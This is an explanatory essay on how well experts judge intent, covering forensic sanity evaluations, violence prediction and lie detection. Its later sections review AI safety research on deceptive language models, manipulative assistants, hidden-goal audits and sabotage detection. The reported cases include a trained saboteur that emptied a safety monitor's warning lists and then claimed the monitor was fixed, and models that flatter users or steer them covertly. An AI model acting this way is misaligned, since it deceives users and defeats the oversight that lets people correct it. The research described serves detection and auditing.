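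Researchers usually cannot check a judgement of past intent against what the person actually intended. Instead they test whether experts who examine the same person agree, and whether irrelevant facts sway them. Predictions are easier to check, because researchers can see what the person goes on to do.

### Agreement about sanity

Legal sanity differs from intent. Hawaii's test considers whether the defendant understood that the act was wrong and could resist the impulse to commit it. Someone who kills a neighbour under the delusion that the neighbour is a demon may intend to kill him and still be legally insane. But to judge either sanity or intent, an evaluator has to reconstruct a past state of mind from interviews, records and other people's accounts.

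In felony cases where a defendant's mental state is in question, Hawaii's courts appoint three evaluators who work independently. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013), in *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*, examined 483 of their reports on 165 defendants. The evaluators all agreed about the defendant's sanity in 55% of cases. The same researchers calculate in *Forensic mental health evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013) that chance alone would have produced unanimous agreement in 31%.

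If each case has a right answer, at least one of the three evaluators was wrong in the 45% of cases where they disagreed. At least 15% of all the opinions were therefore wrong, so average accuracy was at most 85%. It could have been much lower, because three evaluators can agree and all be mistaken.

A rough estimate is possible if each evaluator is right with the same probability, a, and they make their mistakes independently. All three then agree when all are right or all are wrong:

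a³ + (1 − a)³ = 0.55

This gives an accuracy of about 82%. But evaluators who read the same police file and hear the same story from the defendant will probably share some mistakes, which would make them agree more often and make the 82% estimate too high.

The same team studied two other questions that Hawaii puts to three evaluators:

| Question | Defendants or patients | All evaluators agreed |
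|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant fit to stand trial now? | 241 | 71% (first evaluations) |
| Was the defendant sane at the time of the crime? | 165 | 55% |
| Can the patient safely leave hospital? | 62 | 53% |

Fitness for trial concerns the defendant's present state, which an evaluator can examine directly, and the legal criteria are fairly clear. Most defendants were fit, which makes agreement by chance more likely, but the evaluators agreed more about fitness than about sanity even after correcting for this. They agreed about sanity more often when they had diagnosed a psychotic disorder or the defendant had recently been in a psychiatric hospital. They disagreed more often when the defendant had taken drugs or alcohol before the crime, because intoxication is hard to separate from the effects of illness.

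Judges followed the majority opinion of the three evaluators on sanity in 91% of cases, so the choice of evaluator can matter a great deal. If a court had consulted only one of them, picked at random, it would have heard the minority view about 15% of the time.

### The side that hires the expert

Hawaii's evaluators did not work for either side. In many other courts, the prosecution and the defence each hire their own expert, so the experts' opinions could differ because of loyalty to the side that hired them or because of which experts each side chooses.

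In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly assigned each expert to believe, falsely, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used measures of risk.

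Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effect sizes of up to 0.85. If scores follow normal curves, an effect of 0.85 means the average prosecution expert scored an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. The experiment tested only predictions of future risk, so it does not directly show that payment affects opinions about sanity or intent. But both risk measures came with scoring instructions, and experts have more freedom when judging what somebody was thinking.

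The experts did not recognise this bias in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced colleagues.

### Outcomes and judgements of intent

Experts may also disagree about intent because they mean different things by it. To study this, researchers give people a story that states exactly what someone knew and wanted, which leaves nothing to infer from behaviour.

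In the best-known story, devised by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, an adviser tells a company chairman that a new plan will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and approves the plan, which has both effects. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the plan helps the environment, and most people say he did not help it intentionally, although he was equally aware of the effect and indifferent to it.

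Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave both versions to 36 French judges with an average of almost 17 years' experience. Of these judges, 86% considered the harm intentional and 11% considered the help intentional, much the same pattern as among laypeople. This is a problem for legal systems that distinguish wanting a result from merely knowing it will happen. The US Model Penal Code makes this distinction and treats wanting the result as the more serious state of mind.

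A second experiment varied the severity of the harm. Another 32 French judges read about a mayor who approves a new road and does not care about its effect on the environment. In one version, the work temporarily disturbs some animals and everything then returns to normal. In the other, the animals die. On a scale from 1 to 7, judges' agreement that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally averaged 3.33 for the milder outcome and 5.18 for the worse one. If real verdicts follow this pattern, two defendants with identical thoughts could be found guilty of different offences because one's act happened to have a worse outcome.

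Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suggested a less worrying explanation. Some judges may have thought that a temporary disturbance was not harm, and therefore that no harm was caused intentionally. When they gave the story to 80 German law students, the difference between the versions was much smaller, and it was no longer significant once they excluded five students who said the environment had not been harmed.

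They then wrote four stories in which both outcomes were clearly harmful. In one, a doctor's decision to test a drug causes patients to lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither 194 law students nor 200 laypeople gave significantly higher ratings of intent for the worse outcomes. However, participants saw little difference between the two levels of harm. The law students rated the harm 5.4 and 5.7 out of 7, which left little room for an effect on intent ratings. A follow-up study in *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025) made the difference in harm larger and still found no effect among legal experts or laypeople.

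The largest test with judges is by Tobia (2024), in *Legal concepts and legal expertise*, which included 131 from the United States.

| Participants | Intent rating, milder outcome | Intent rating, worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 French judges (Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde) | 3.33 | 5.18 |
| 80 German law students, same story (Prochownik and colleagues) | 4.20 | 4.95 |
| 131 US judges (Tobia) | 3.38 | 3.26 |
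| US law students (Tobia) | 4.22 | 4.19 |
| Laypeople recruited online (Tobia) | 4.61 | 5.45 |

An effect as large as the one among the French judges would very likely have shown up in a group of 131. The stories and legal systems differed, so the French result may still be right for the story used in that study, but it is weak evidence that judges in general see more intent behind worse harm. The American judges also gave lower ratings when asked about intent in the legal sense (3.05) than in the ordinary sense (3.69). Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde did not ask their judges to answer as if in court, and they acknowledged that this might matter.

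The contrast between harm and help has held up better, but people who judge the two differently are not necessarily making a mistake. Prochownik and colleagues point out that German law can count a harmful side effect as intentional if the person foresaw it, even if they didn't want it. Lawyers have no reason to apply that rule to a chairman who helps the environment. So the same answer could be correct in one country and wrong in another, even when everyone agrees on what the chairman was thinking.

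Character is harder to justify as a reason for finding intent. *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, by Strohmaier and Kneer, reports five experiments with 1,446 participants, who judged that a company director had caused a harmful side effect more intentionally if he was a morally bad person. Legal professionals showed the same effect as laypeople. The severity of the outcome had only limited and inconsistent effects, unlike in the original French study, which Kneer also led.

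Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements of what someone should have foreseen. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which 84 German judges assessed a case, but only some were told how it ended. Those who knew were more inclined to find negligence. Negligence does not require intent, but a judge who thinks a result was obvious may also find it easier to believe that the defendant expected it.

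### Clinicians' predictions of violence

A psychiatrist assessing a patient's risk of violence has to estimate what the patient is likely to do, whether or not the patient already intends to do it. A patient who attacks someone in March may have had no plan to do so when the psychiatrist assessed them in January.

In *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) studied patients whom clinicians had assessed in a psychiatric emergency department. They paired each patient who had worried the clinicians with one who had not, matching them on age group, race, sex and admission status, and followed both groups in the community for six months. In that time, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others.

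Because the two groups were the same size, we can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates from these percentages. The clinicians had flagged 60% (53/(53 + 36)) of the patients who became violent and 42% (47/(47 + 64)) of those who did not. That is a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 0.24 for people judging lies in the laboratory. The matching also made the task harder, because the clinicians could not improve their scores by knowing, for example, that young people are more often violent than old people.

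The clinicians' predictions for women were no better than chance. The women were violent slightly more often than the men, and more often than the clinicians had expected. The thesis *Comparing Risk Assessments with Female and Male Civil Psychiatric Patients* also reports that male and female psychiatric patients have comparable rates of violence. Clinicians who assume that women are seldom dangerous will therefore overlook many dangerous women.

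*Psychiatrists Cannot Accurately Foresee Which Patients Will Be Violent* (Swanson, Robertson and colleagues, 2013) cites this study in support of its title. The title is a fair summary if "accurately" means well enough to justify detaining someone on a clinician's prediction. But the predictions were somewhat informative about the men, and Lidz and colleagues thought that earlier research had undervalued clinical judgement.

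Disagreement between experts may itself be a useful warning. In the Hawaii research, courts released 43 of the 62 patients whose readiness to leave hospital the evaluators had assessed. Within three years, 10 of the 29 patients whom all the evaluators had thought ready (34.5%) were back in hospital, compared with 10 of the 14 about whom they had disagreed (71.4%). These groups are small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

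### Clinicians compared with statistical tools

A risk assessment tool uses the same questions for everyone, such as how often the person has been violent before. Actuarial tools add up the answers using a fixed formula. Structured professional judgement tools give the clinician a list of factors to consider but leave the final rating to them.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen et al., 2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 assessments of the risk of offending. The tools' total scores predicted violence, and offending in general, significantly better than unaided judgement did. Direct comparison matters because a tool and a clinician tested in different prisons may have faced very different tasks.

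Consistency is probably part of the reason. When the Hawaii researchers asked 46 certified evaluators to rank 21 factors that might bear on a patient's release, past violence was the only one that more than half of them endorsed. The evaluators were almost evenly split on what the law required them to decide. A tool specifies in advance which factors to consider and what to assess, and its designers can choose those factors based on what earlier patients went on to do.

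Tools for predicting violence still make many mistakes. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal* reports that, on average, 41% of the people classed as high risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9% of those classed as low risk. The high-risk group was therefore about four and a half times as likely to offend violently, but most of its members did not. Actuarial tools and structured professional judgement did about equally well.

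These figures depend on how researchers find out about violence. In a review of 50 studies of tools for predicting violence and crime after patients left hospital, 47 relied mainly on new criminal offences, and only three used reports from patients or people who knew them. If a tool predicts that a patient won't be violent, and the patient then hits a relative who never calls the police, a study that relies on recorded offences will count the prediction as correct. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to have a high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical methods.

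Self-harm is harder to predict with either method. In a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, covering 22,499 people, clinicians working without tools flagged 31% of those who later harmed themselves and 15% of those who did not, a d′ of about 0.5. Only 22% of the people they flagged later harmed themselves. In 2017, Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Under official guidance in England since 2022, clinicians should not use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, and should concentrate on what each patient needs.

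### Predictions that lead to treatment

Clinicians act on their predictions. If a doctor thinks a patient will attack someone and treatment prevents the attack, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

Suppose clinicians flag 100 patients as likely to become violent, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Among another 100 patients whom they do not flag, 20 would become violent. The flagged group has three times the risk. The hospital treats everyone in that group and prevents 40 of the 60 from becoming violent, which leaves 20 violent patients in each group. A researcher who compares only these outcomes will wrongly conclude that the clinicians cannot predict violence.

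Lidz and colleagues matched patients on admission status, which partly addresses this problem because it avoids comparing flagged patients who went into hospital with unflagged patients who went home. But staff may still have given different treatment to the patients who worried them. The problem is worse when a court refuses to release patients, because nobody learns what they would have done outside.

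Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. In Hawaii, staff may have watched patients more closely when evaluators had disagreed about them, and sent them back to hospital at the first sign of trouble. Returns to hospital would then partly reflect the evaluators' doubts, not just the patients' behaviour.

### True and false statements about plans

In September 2008, police in Finland questioned a student named Matti Saari about videos of him firing a gun, and let him keep the weapon. The next day he killed ten people at his college. According to The Psychologist, cases like his led psychologists who study lie detection to look at plans as well as past events. The Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag (2010) described four real cases in which someone had to decide whether a statement about the future was true, and three of them ended in multiple deaths.

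In a typical experiment, some people plan a harmless errand and others plan a mock crime, with the errand as their cover story. Researchers stop both groups before they can act and ask them what they are going to do. Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013), in *True and false intentions*, added unexpected questions about how people had planned the errand, and truth tellers answered in more detail than liars.

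Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions*, found that unexpected questions also helped to distinguish true from false accounts of a planned trip. People who had made such a trip before gave more detail only in some conditions, although the researchers had expected memories of the earlier trip to help them. If past trips do supply details, an experienced traveller could use them to make a false plan sound real.

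Differences in detail between groups do not guarantee accurate judgements. In the trial described earlier, training police investigators to ask about planning did not make them significantly more accurate. Some honest people plan little. A tourist who intends to find a hotel on arrival would have few details to offer, and an officer could easily take the vague answer for a cover story.

Because the researchers assign the plans, these experiments leave out people who are undecided or who will change their minds. The questions also test only whether the stated plan is real. Someone who intends both to visit a museum and to attack it can describe planning the visit in as much detail as any other visitor.

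### Watching for a crime about to happen

Camera operators usually can't question the people they watch. To test whether operators can predict a crime, researchers show people real footage that stops just before a theft or an assault, mixed with similar footage in which no crime followed. One British set contained ten clips leading up to crimes around Nottingham city centre and ten matched clips without a crime.

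*Who's the Thief?* (Koller, Wetter and Hofer, 2015) used real footage to test whether people could recognise thieves from their behaviour before the theft. An account of the study in The Psychologist describes this as a skill that police have and could teach to camera operators. It suggests that police might do better at this than at judging suspects in interviews, where innocent and guilty people may behave alike because both are trying to convince the officer of their innocence. A thief in a crowd may behave differently from the people nearby, because the thief is choosing a victim while they are going about their business.

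Most other studies have found no benefit from experience. Marchment and Gill, in *How robust is the evidence base*, screened 7,033 studies for tests of whether people can recognise suspicious behaviour and found only 11 that met their criteria. Seven of these compared experienced camera operators with other people. Overall, experts did not differ significantly from novices, and accuracy was around chance. Knowing the area may help, but a test with unfamiliar streets would miss this benefit.

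How viewers watch a scene may matter more than their job. In one study reported in The Psychologist, professional experience made no difference to how well people predicted antisocial acts, but the more accurate viewers spent longer looking at the faces of people who were alone and the bodies of people who were interacting. They also tended to describe correctly who belonged to which group. Noticing that a man has been following two strangers may be more useful than noticing that he looks nervous.

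Officers' explanations of their suspicions are less useful. In three experiments, officers and laypeople judged whether people were concealing an object. Both groups could readily name the behaviour that had made them suspicious, but that behaviour was unrelated to who was hiding something.

Such tests probably also make the job look easier than it is. An operator may watch for many hours without seeing a theft, so the problem of rare events in airport screening applies here too. If someone intends to steal but changes their mind, the footage shows no crime, and researchers may use it as an example of innocent behaviour.

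### Judging intent compared with judging lies

Experts seem to do better with intent than with lies when they have information beyond a person's manner. A psychiatrist predicting violence may know that the patient has attacked people before, and an evaluator judging sanity may have hospital records from around the time of the crime. Judges in the standard lie experiment have only a short statement from a stranger. The results with camera footage suggest that the advantage largely disappears without that extra information.

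Intent is also harder to judge in other ways. What a speaker believes determines whether a statement is a lie, but people who know everything a person thought can still disagree about whether a foreseen side effect was intentional. A plan can also change after an expert has judged it correctly. If a man abandons a robbery on the way to the bank, an officer who predicted the robbery an hour earlier would have been right about his intent but wrong about what he would do.

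Hospitals and prisons can record what happened to thousands of people and use the results to improve their prediction tools, a practical advantage over judging lies or past intent. A court that decides what a defendant was thinking seldom gets comparable feedback, because even a DNA test that identifies the killer cannot establish whether he meant to kill.

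## Experiments on detecting lies and hidden goals in AI systems

Researchers can instruct an AI system to lie, or train a goal into it, and then test whether anyone can detect the lie or the goal, whereas a court cannot control what a defendant intended. Developers make a large language model by training a program to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. How either behaves depends on its training and its prompt, which is the text it receives and often includes instructions the user never sees.

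### A game with two suspects

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors played at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One copy was told to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed to deceive. Both were told that their survival depended on persuading the player to shut off the other, so the truthful copy was in much the same position as an innocent suspect. The player could ask each copy up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

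Players finished 415 games and chose the deceptive copy in 235 of them, or 56.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 61%). Choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one, because the player can compare them. In a two-way choice, accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), so the players' d′ was √2 × z(0.566), or about 0.24, the same as the mean for people judging other people in Bond and DePaulo. The exact match is partly luck, since the players, unlike most laboratory judges, could ask questions.

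Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Players made a direct accusation in 37% of games, and they were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest. This difference falls just short of statistical significance, and players who were already confused may have been quicker to accuse. Asking about details of the case did not help either, perhaps because both copies knew the same facts.

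The two copies did answer differently:

| Average per answer | Truthful copy | Deceptive copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A simple statistical classifier that used these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceptive copy 75.6% of the time, a d′ of about 1. Even a player who always shut off the copy with the shorter answers would have been right 60.8% of the time. But the classifier was trained on hundreds of solved games, while most players were presumably new to the game. The equations that predict human lies have the same advantage over a detective.

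Candussio and colleagues suggest that players ignored the most useful cues. But they did not measure how each cue was related to the players' choices, as Hartwig and Bond did for human speakers, so the players may have noticed the hedging and given more weight to something misleading. The cues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 and these instructions, and the more capable models available by 2026 might show fewer of them.

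The players had no training, so the study doesn't show how well an experienced interrogator would do. As in most experiments with people, the researchers also assigned the deception. The label "deceptive" refers to the copy's instructions, and the copy could choose when to lie, so any particular answer may have been honest.

### People who do not expect deception

Players of RogueAI knew that one of the two copies might lie to them. People who ask an AI system for advice usually have no such warning, and few seem to suspect a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones. In the financial discussions, 13.2% of those who used one manipulative assistant and 28.9% of those who used the other mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared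 with none of those who used the neutral assistant. In the emotional discussions, the three groups did not differ significantly. These figures are minimums, because nobody asked participants about ulterior motives and some may have noticed signs without mentioning them.

Shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) did worse, although the researchers asked them directly about bias. When a search page or chatbot only placed sponsored products favourably, detection accuracy was about 3%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so this figure is not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing in a lie-detection experiment. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored products, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, or 14.6% if it had been told to hide what it was doing.

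Warnings make people more suspicious. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an agent that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. About half of them saw warnings that named the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the warnings rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 for those who didn't. The warnings also reduced the average shift in people's beliefs towards the agent's aim, from 15.3 to 3.3 points out of 100.

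However, every participant was talking to a manipulative agent, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings made people better judges or just more distrustful. The clinicians who learned that some of their patients were actors became more suspicious of genuine patients too. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some participants an honest agent and occasional false warnings.

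The warnings were reliable only because the software could read the agent's own plan for each reply. Two of the researchers, who knew the list of tactics and could take their time, independently labelled 100 replies for manipulation. Their agreement was only moderate (between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When a language model labelled the same replies, its agreement with the researchers was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11).

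### Audits of models with planted goals

Specialists who look for hidden goals can use more evidence than a conversation provides. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a training process scores answers. Four teams of researchers then tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

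The task was much harder than choosing between "truth" and "lie", because a team that guessed would almost certainly have been wrong. But with only four teams, the success rate among similar teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The exercise also used only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to an AI auditor. The auditor could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. In one example of how the auditor works, a model's internal activity suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, and the auditor confirmed this by questioning the model. Single attempts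 often failed because the auditor fixed on an early theory, much as the detectives in Peekskill did with Jeffrey Deskovic. Pooling the findings of many attempts more than tripled the success rate. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the auditor, so the results may overstate how well it performs.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions without this training. An automated auditor put all five through about 2,100 test conversations and tasks. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without knowing how the researchers had trained each model.

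Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so the score alone is modest evidence of skill. The examples Bowman found are more convincing. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

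The automated auditor's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but these notes were lost among thousands of others, many of them about lesser misconduct. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The models had not been trained to hide their actions, so the result shows that a specialist can recognise open sabotage, but it is weak evidence about whether one could recognise sabotage by a model that tries to look innocent.

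Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI auditor on a wider range of targets. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The auditor could make ten guesses about each model, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Auditor | Models examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams of researchers | One with a hidden goal | Three teams found it |
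| AI auditor, single attempts | The same model | 13% succeeded |
| AI auditor, many attempts pooled | The same model | 42% succeeded |
| Specialist with an automated auditor | Three saboteurs, two harmless | All five classified correctly |
| Automated auditor alone | The same five | One saboteur identified |
| AI auditor, chat only | 56 with hidden behaviours | 35.5% succeeded |
| AI auditor with the best extra tool | The same 56 | 58.0% succeeded |

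In the best tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Another tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but it reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, just as police interrogation methods that produce more confessions can also produce more false ones. The auditor wasted time investigating these false admissions.

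Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. A single accuracy figure for audits would therefore mean little, and nobody knows which type a model would resemble if its goal arose by accident.

### Whether a model has really deceived anyone

Researchers know what they trained or instructed these models to do, but this does not show whether a model deceived anyone. A person who follows an experimenter's instruction to lie about a favourite holiday knows the true answer and tries to make the listener believe a false one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that it is much harder to establish what a language model believes or is trying to achieve. Without that knowledge,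 researchers cannot confidently label examples of strategic deception or use them to test a detection method.

Researchers have adapted a scale of deception from studies of animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything, and the insect cannot stop it. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden to play, without knowing that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. Only the last example, a poker player's bluff, is clearly strategic, because the player bluffs for the effect it will have on what an opponent believes.

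One way to tell a habit from a strategy is to change what the audience believes. If a dog keeps whining in the same way after its owner has plainly stopped being fooled, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing its prompt, but the results are rarely clear.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think a habit is more likely after such narrow training,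 but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that writes a character's lies may, like a novelist, not be trying to deceive the reader. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the answer also described the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as a thriller would, so the model may have been writing fiction.

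Newer and larger Google models mostly said they would not expect to see such prompts in real use, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking the models about the prompts may itself have prompted the doubt, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda acknowledge. RogueAI is open to the same objection, especially in the case where a villain impersonates a superhero. This may not matter much to an ordinary user, since a false answer about money does the same harm whether the model meant to deceive or was playing a part. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a detector that works on role-play would also catch a model with a real aim of its own.

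A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it said that it was Qwen, although it normally gives its own name. When they then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. After the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always brought back its usual identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. The simplest explanation may be that the original prompt had convinced Gemini, in which case its answer was an honest mistake rather than a lie.

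### Ways round the labelling problem

One alternative is to look for statements that a model believes to be false and ignore why it makes them. This avoids judging intent and makes examples easier to collect. But researchers still have to decide whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement, and they have to know what the model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears may have come to treat that answer as correct.

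Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If it states a plan to deceive, as one of the saboteurs' did, the label is usually clear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider this method sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. However, the written reasoning does not always match what produced the answer, and a model that deceived without writing down a plan would be labelled honest. Tests that rely on these labels would therefore not show whether a detector works on the cases hardest to find.

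A third approach is to train a belief into the model, for example with thousands of invented documents that treat it as fact. This sometimes works, but researchers have to check that the model has accepted the belief, using the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer find out by asking. Effects on the model's other behaviour are more convincing evidence, but relying on them limits which beliefs researchers can study.

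Real incidents, which the next section examines, don't depend on artificial prompts and often involve actions as well as words. For example, an agent may report running a test when its records show that it did not, a kind of contradiction that is seldom possible for a chatbot. But real incidents also have more possible explanations, including error and habit, and nobody gave the system a known goal beforehand. Finally, a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic ones. The DeepMind researchers do not rule this out, but they point out that nobody could confirm it without some reliable examples of strategic deception. They consider all five approaches worthwhile but none sufficient.

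### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Someone's actions are often easy to predict from their beliefs and wants, but inferring their wants from their actions requires some idea of what they believe and how sensibly they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can supply this information. Their paper was about machines that try to learn what people want, but the mathematics applies to any observed agent.

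They describe an agent in three parts. The reward function, R, gives the value that the agent places on each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The policy, π, is what the agent actually does in every situation. An observer who knows π is looking for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

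p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent pursues its goals.

A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and show that this does not help. Among the simplest explanations are an agent that wants nothing and just follows π, and an agent that values doing exactly what it does. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Let −R be the opposite of the goal R, and let −p be a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

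(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and can see both hands. If she calls, she wins £100 with the better hand and loses £100 with the worse one. Folding costs her nothing more. She calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one.

| | Alice has the better hand | Alice has the worse hand |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Calls | Folds |
| Value of calling if she wants money | +100 | −100 |
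| Value of calling if she wants Bob to win | −100 | +100 |
| Value of folding under either goal | 0 | 0 |

Alice will call in the first case and fold in the second if she wants money and always chooses the better option. She will do the same if she wants Bob to win and always chooses the worse option for that purpose. Both explanations fit everything she does, but the second is absurd. The assumption that people do not consistently defeat their own purposes rules it out.

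Opposite goals can also fit the same action when the agent is perfectly sensible. In a version of the game that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice has a full house and cannot see Bob's cards. Only one of the 990 pairs he could hold would beat her, but he is playing very confidently. If Alice wants money and goes by the cards, she expects to win and calls. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she may take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair, and so she also calls. If the chance that he has it were 90%, a figure invented for illustration, calling would lose her £80 on average, which is what she wants.

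Observers could separate these two explanations by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Looking at how she decides could also help. If she were a computer program, observers could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Interpretability tools are appealing because they could allow this kind of check, but observers must first know what each part of the program represents, which is often unclear inside a language model.

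Although part of the argument is proved, the claim that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complicated than the silly ones is a conjecture, and which programs count as simple depends on the programming language. The argument about reversed goals requires only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write. In practice, a modest assumption of competence rules out many of the strange explanations, but it can be hard to justify for an AI agent that makes frequent mistakes. In the sabotage experiment, a search for flaws that might be subtle sabotage found some even in the harmless models' work. To be sure of sabotage, Treutlein and colleagues had to look for destructive acts that a mistake could not explain, or for an explicit statement of intent.

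### What people assume about one another

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. A detective who asks who stood to gain from a death assumes that people like money and fear prison. An airport agent who expects a former student to know the way from the station assumes that people remember places they have lived. People also recognise common failings, so they can attribute a missed appointment to forgetfulness rather than a wish to miss it.

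These assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. But people have enough in common for the assumptions to be useful, and observers can often check them by asking what they themselves would do in the other person's place.

Researchers studying animals can usually start from a few basic drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, but there is no agreed list for language models. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but the model does not necessarily want to reduce them, just as evolution favours animals that leave descendants without making them think about descendants. An observer who sees a model give a false answer may therefore be unsure of both the model's beliefs and its goals.

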